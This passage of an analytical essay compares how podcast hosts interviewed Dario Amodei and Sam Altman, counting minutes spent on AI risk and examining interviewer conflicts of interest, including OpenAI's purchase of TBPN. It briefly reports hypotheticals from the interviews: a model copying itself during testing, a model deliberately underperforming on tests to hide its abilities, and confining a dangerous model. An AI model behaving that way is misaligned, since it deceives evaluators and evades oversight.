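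Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent covers deliberate misuse as well as AI acting on its own, so even an exact quotation of it can mislead when used to support a claim about the second risk alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him correctly, but as evidence that company leaders share a concern about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Growiec and Prettner present his range alongside a scenario in which AI takes over, and their model leaves out deliberate misuse. The part of his estimate that concerns AI acting on its own must be smaller than the full range, but he did not say how much smaller.

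### The predictions for 2024

Amodei made predictions for 2024 on Bartlett's show. Predictions for a particular year can be checked against events, unlike a P(doom), which nobody can check while civilization survives. But the episode's notes mention "detailed predictions" for 2024 and 2025 without listing any, and the articles that spread his estimate of catastrophe did not mention them either, so there is no written record to compare with what happened.

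Amodei's later forecasts give some idea of his reliability. Kahn judged in January 2026 that Amodei had been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities but less accurate about its effects. Early in 2025, for example, Amodei had said that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true at Anthropic, but put the share at 20 to 40 percent at most other businesses. Amodei may have been generalizing from his own company, where people adopt new models sooner than almost anyone else. Checking whether he made the same mistake about 2024 would require listening to the recording from 1:21:50.

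## The same guests with Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman

Amodei and Altman also gave long interviews to podcasters who do not work in venture capital, so we can compare hosts with the same guest. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, questioned Amodei in August 2023, two months before Bartlett did. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, interviewed Altman in March 2024, two months before Bartlett did, and Amodei in November 2024. If Bartlett's job steered him away from risk, we would expect him to have spent less time on it than either of them. He spent less time on risk with Amodei than Patel did, but more than Fridman did.

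### Minutes on risk and business

The table applies the earlier counting rules to Patel's chapter list and to the section headings in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

| Interview with Amodei | Length | Risk | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, August 2023 | 119 min | 52 min (44%) | 15 min (13%) |
| Bartlett, October 2023 | 109 min | 29 min (27%) | 10 min (9%) |
| Fridman, November 2024 | 163 min | 15 min (9%) | 39 min (24%) |

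Patel's 52 minutes include two chapters on securing Anthropic's models against theft. Without them, his share falls to 37%. Fridman's share rises to 21% if his section on government regulation counts as risk, but only to 15% without the half of that section about OpenAI and why Amodei left it. Bartlett's share was 34% on a similarly broad count. It matches Fridman's only if the count is narrow for Bartlett and broad for Fridman.

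The transcripts also show how far chapter titles can mislead. Patel's chapter "Economic Usefulness" sounds commercial, but he spends most of it asking when AI will match human workers and whether it could speed up its own development. His real business questions, about revenue and investors, come in a chapter named after the trust that oversees Anthropic and take less than three and a half minutes, or 3% of the interview. Fridman's title misleads in the opposite direction. About four minutes of his section on Claude's ability to operate a computer are about the damage it could do, scams, and whether anyone could confine a dangerous model. Bartlett's titles may be off by similar amounts.

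Fridman's figure is low partly because of timing. By November 2024, Anthropic had released several models he wanted to discuss, and Amodei had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good AI could do. Their discussion of the essay takes up 19 minutes. In the same episode, Fridman also interviewed Amanda Askell and Chris Olah, two Anthropic researchers who work on making models safe, and he may have saved some questions for them.

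Yudkowsky appeared on both shows in the spring of 2023, shortly before he talked to Bartlett. Counting minutes would be of little use for him, since he talks about the danger of AI no matter who interviews him.

### What follow-up questions brought out

Amodei's most useful answer in Patel's interview took little more than a minute and was about protecting Claude 2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Patel asked whether Anthropic's security could stop a determined government from stealing them. Amodei said the company wanted an attack to cost more than training a rival model, but was not there yet. If stealing the weights were a state's top priority, he said, "They would succeed." Patel then asked how long that would stay true. Amodei's admission that a state could steal the weights is strong evidence because it is specific and unflattering to Anthropic.

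He was just as persistent about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. In ten minutes he asked five questions, each building on the last answer:

- What happens inside a model when Anthropic aligns it? Amodei said that nobody really knows.
- What would the company have to see in a future model to be satisfied? Amodei could only sketch a process, in which researchers train a model and then look inside it with something like an X-ray. He did not expect ever to have a guarantee.
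- Why should that work? Patel said he still didn't understand the intuition. A country could send out economists to study restaurants, tourism and baking, he said, and still not know whether a recession was coming. Amodei replied that a brain scan can predict better than chance whether someone is a psychopath, so broad features might be enough.
- Is it safe to rely on experiments here, or does the world need a mathematical proof? Amodei wanted to understand the underlying mechanisms, and thought that many small discoveries would get there.
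- Does the case for Anthropic as a business depend on this research also making models more capable? Amodei said no.

A listener learns that in 2023 Anthropic's plan for checking its models depended on a method that Amodei called nowhere near ready. A single question about whether he took alignment seriously would not have revealed this.

Patel also came back to things. When Amodei joked that people might one day build AGI in a bunker next to a nuclear power plant, Patel waited twenty minutes and then asked whether he really expected to be in a bunker within two or three years. (Amodei said it was a metaphor.)

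But Patel did not follow up on some answers. When he asked whether Anthropic was speeding up the industry, Amodei said the costs were "not zero" but that his company had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter. Once it had happened, he added, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". The obvious next question was whether those things made the race even faster, but Patel asked why AI had not yet made any scientific discoveries.

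Patel didn't get a number from Amodei either. He asked him to divide his probability among three possibilities: that aligning AI is trivial, that it is difficult but a big company could do it, or that it is practically impossible. Amodei said he was "not super into" such questions and was more interested in what could shift the odds. Two months later, Amodei gave Bartlett the 10 to 25 percent estimate that spread through the press. But Bartlett had asked a different question, and Amodei had already given a similar range at a conference in July, so Bartlett's technique may have had little to do with the answer.

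Patel asked Amodei what could shift the odds. Amodei said he would worry more if researchers looked inside a model and found that problems moved around in it instead of going away. This answer is more useful than the percentage for understanding his views, because it describes evidence that would change his mind.

### The scaling policy

All three hosts asked Amodei how a lab should decide that a model is too dangerous. A few weeks before Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, Patel asked when a model would become so capable that Amodei would not want to test it. He then interrupted the answer to point out that a model being tested for the ability to copy itself might do so. Amodei said the thresholds should be set far below the point of danger. Testers would check for early signs, such as whether a model can open a cloud-computing account and make some money, and test more strictly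 as models grew.

The policy had already been published when Fridman interviewed Amodei, and Fridman asked him to explain it. The answer runs for almost eleven minutes. Fridman interrupts twice, once to say "I love it" and once to list the dangers Amodei has just described. The answer is a very good explanation for newcomers. Amodei goes through the policy's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, one by one. Most models of the time were at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 when it could help terrorists or other non-state groups do serious harm, and ASL-4 when it could help even a knowledgeable state do so.

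Fridman did follow up, asking when Anthropic would reach the next levels and how hard it would be to respond. Amodei said the company was arguing internally about the date and that he would not be surprised to reach ASL-3 in 2025. Although the question was mild, he also volunteered that Anthropic had not yet specified its ASL-4 safeguards, a serious gap in its safety policy. At that level, he said, a model might deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do, so the company would need checks that do not rely on the model's own answers.

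Amodei was frankest about such policies later, when Fridman asked about regulation. He said that nobody should trust the companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own, and that it does little good for three out of five companies to be careful if the other two are not. Fridman hadn't challenged him; some guests will raise the objections themselves if a sympathetic interviewer gives them twenty minutes.

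The same approach failed when Fridman asked why Amodei had left OpenAI. Amodei denied that it was about the Microsoft deal or selling products, and talked for several minutes about having a vision of one's own. About halfway through, he said he didn't know how to be more specific, and Fridman accepted this.

Bartlett spent seven minutes on the scaling policy, longer than Patel spent on testing dangerous models, but the chapter list does not show how Bartlett asked about it.

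### Altman on power, the board and capital letters

None of the section headings in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* mentions risk or safety, but about five minutes of the conversation concern safety and political bias, and another five concern who should control AGI and whether people could lose control of it. Together they make up 9% of the interview, which runs just under two hours. Bartlett spent 14% of his interview with Altman on the subject, or 9% without ethics and regulation, so the two hosts gave it about the same share of their time, though Fridman's interview was more than twice as long.

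Fridman and Altman spend 87 seconds on whether people could lose control of AGI. Altman says this is not his top worry and that some safety researchers have become too fixated on it. Fridman then asks why Altman does not use capital letters in his tweets, and they discuss that for three and a half minutes.

Fridman was much more thorough about the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and spent most of the first 24 minutes on the crisis and its aftermath. He asked whether the board had too much power, how OpenAI chose the new members, what the low points were and whether Altman could sleep. He never asked what the board thought Altman had done wrong. When he asked about Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI scientist who took part in the dismissal, Altman said he hoped they would work together for the rest of his career. Sutskever resigned two months later, in the week of Bartlett's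 interview.

Yet Fridman got an answer on this subject that critics of OpenAI would want to quote. More than an hour later, he asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman said that no one person should have it. He then conceded that the board had the legal right to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure and said it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and claim that the board could simply fire him. Altman had often pointed to the board's power over him as a safeguard, so this was a real admission, and he made it in response to a simple question from a friendly host.

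Fridman also asked Altman about theft by foreign governments. "They're trying," Altman said. Fridman asked what kind of accent they had, and Altman declined to say more. Patel asked his guest whether the company could stop them, and the guest said plainly that it could not. Patel was interviewing a different person, and Altman might have refused to answer him too. But Fridman never asked Altman whether OpenAI's defences would hold.

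### Preparation, transcripts and money

Patel's questions draw on a lot of reading. He brought up Amodei's Senate testimony from the week before, an Anthropic document on how hard alignment might be, and OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that Amodei had worked on. Patel called the fear behind that decision laughable in hindsight and asked whether the new warnings about biological weapons were any better. Amodei said there was far more evidence now, but that the danger he had told the Senate to expect in two or three years "could be 50-50".

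Fridman had read *Machines of Loving Grace* closely and uses Claude for programming. He also asked Amodei questions from Reddit users and one that Claude had suggested. These questions give his interviews a wider range but rarely build on each other.

Both hosts publish full, timestamped transcripts, which is probably their greatest advantage over Bartlett as sources. Anyone who doubts a quotation can quickly find the passage and see what came before it. The transcripts need some care because they can contain errors. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, a Reddit user complains that Claude behaves like a "pure tentacle grandmother", where Fridman must have said "puritanical".

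Fridman asks his listeners to support the show by looking at its sponsors. Neither host discloses an investment in the guest's company in these interviews or on their pages, but this is weak evidence that they have none, since a host can own shares without mentioning them. Like Bartlett, both hosts need famous guests. Patel remarked that Amodei did hardly any podcasts apart from his. Amodei said that he kept a low profile on purpose and wanted people to judge a company by its incentives, because "friendly faces can be misleading".

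### An interviewer with a stake in Anthropic

Bartlett's firm apparently had no shares in Anthropic, but Anjney Midha, who interviewed Amodei for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in September 2023, had personally invested in the company. Andreessen Horowitz's biography of him, *Anjney Midha*, lists Anthropic among his personal investments. Roof, in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*, calls him an early investor, and 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) calls him a founding investor. None of these sources gives a date for a sale, and shares in a private company are hard to sell, so he very probably still held his at the time of the interview.

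The interview does not make this clear. Amodei and Midha begin by recalling the phone call in which Amodei and a co-founder told Midha they planned to start Anthropic. Midha asked what they would need. He thought he could find $500,000, but Amodei told him he meant $500 million. An attentive reader might guess that Midha put in some money. But the note about him at the end lists seven company boards he sits on, including Anthropic's competitor Mistral, and leaves out his investment in Anthropic.

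Midha did ask about safety, specifically how Anthropic could keep making its models more powerful while arguing that this should not happen too fast. Amodei described a system of gates, in which a lab must show that a model is safe before moving to the next level, much like the policy Anthropic published that month. Midha then asked about the biggest trade-off of such gates, and Amodei warned against red tape, which could let authoritarian countries get ahead. The question is fair, but it invites the guest to talk about the downsides of caution. Midha did not ask who would check that a model had passed, or what Anthropic would do if one failed. With a couple of minutes left, he turned to advice for the founders in the room.

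The conversation lasted only about twenty minutes, so it would be unfair to expect it to go as deep as Patel's interview. Even so, Bartlett looks fairly independent compared with Midha. Both are investors, but Midha stood to gain financially if the man he was interviewing succeeded.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought a show, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). TBPN is a live programme about technology and business. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, broadcast for three hours every weekday and interview founders, investors and executives. They bang a gong when a guest announces a new funding round, according to CTV News' *OpenAI buys tech talk show TBPN in push to shape AI narrative*. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

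OpenAI promised that TBPN's hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, the company said it wanted to use their talent for communications and marketing outside the show. TBPN's staff report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and joked that he would help by occasionally making a stupid decision.

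He may mean it, and a show that flattered its owner would soon lose the credibility that OpenAI paid for. But the hosts now have conflicting jobs, because they are supposed to question OpenAI on air while they help improve its image off air. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* suggested that OpenAI bought the show to change how the public sees AI, at a time when surveys showed that many people viewed it badly. A promise of editorial independence does not remove the conflict, because OpenAI pays the hosts even if they choose every question freely.

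The deal also changed where TBPN's money comes from. The show took in about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and was on course for more than $30 million in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy*. Its sponsors included Google's Gemini, which competes with OpenAI's models, and Ramp, one of the companies Bartlett invested in. The show is winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. Advertisers also put pressure on a host, but a show with several of them can risk annoying one. TBPN now depends on a single company, whose chief executive has been one of its guests.
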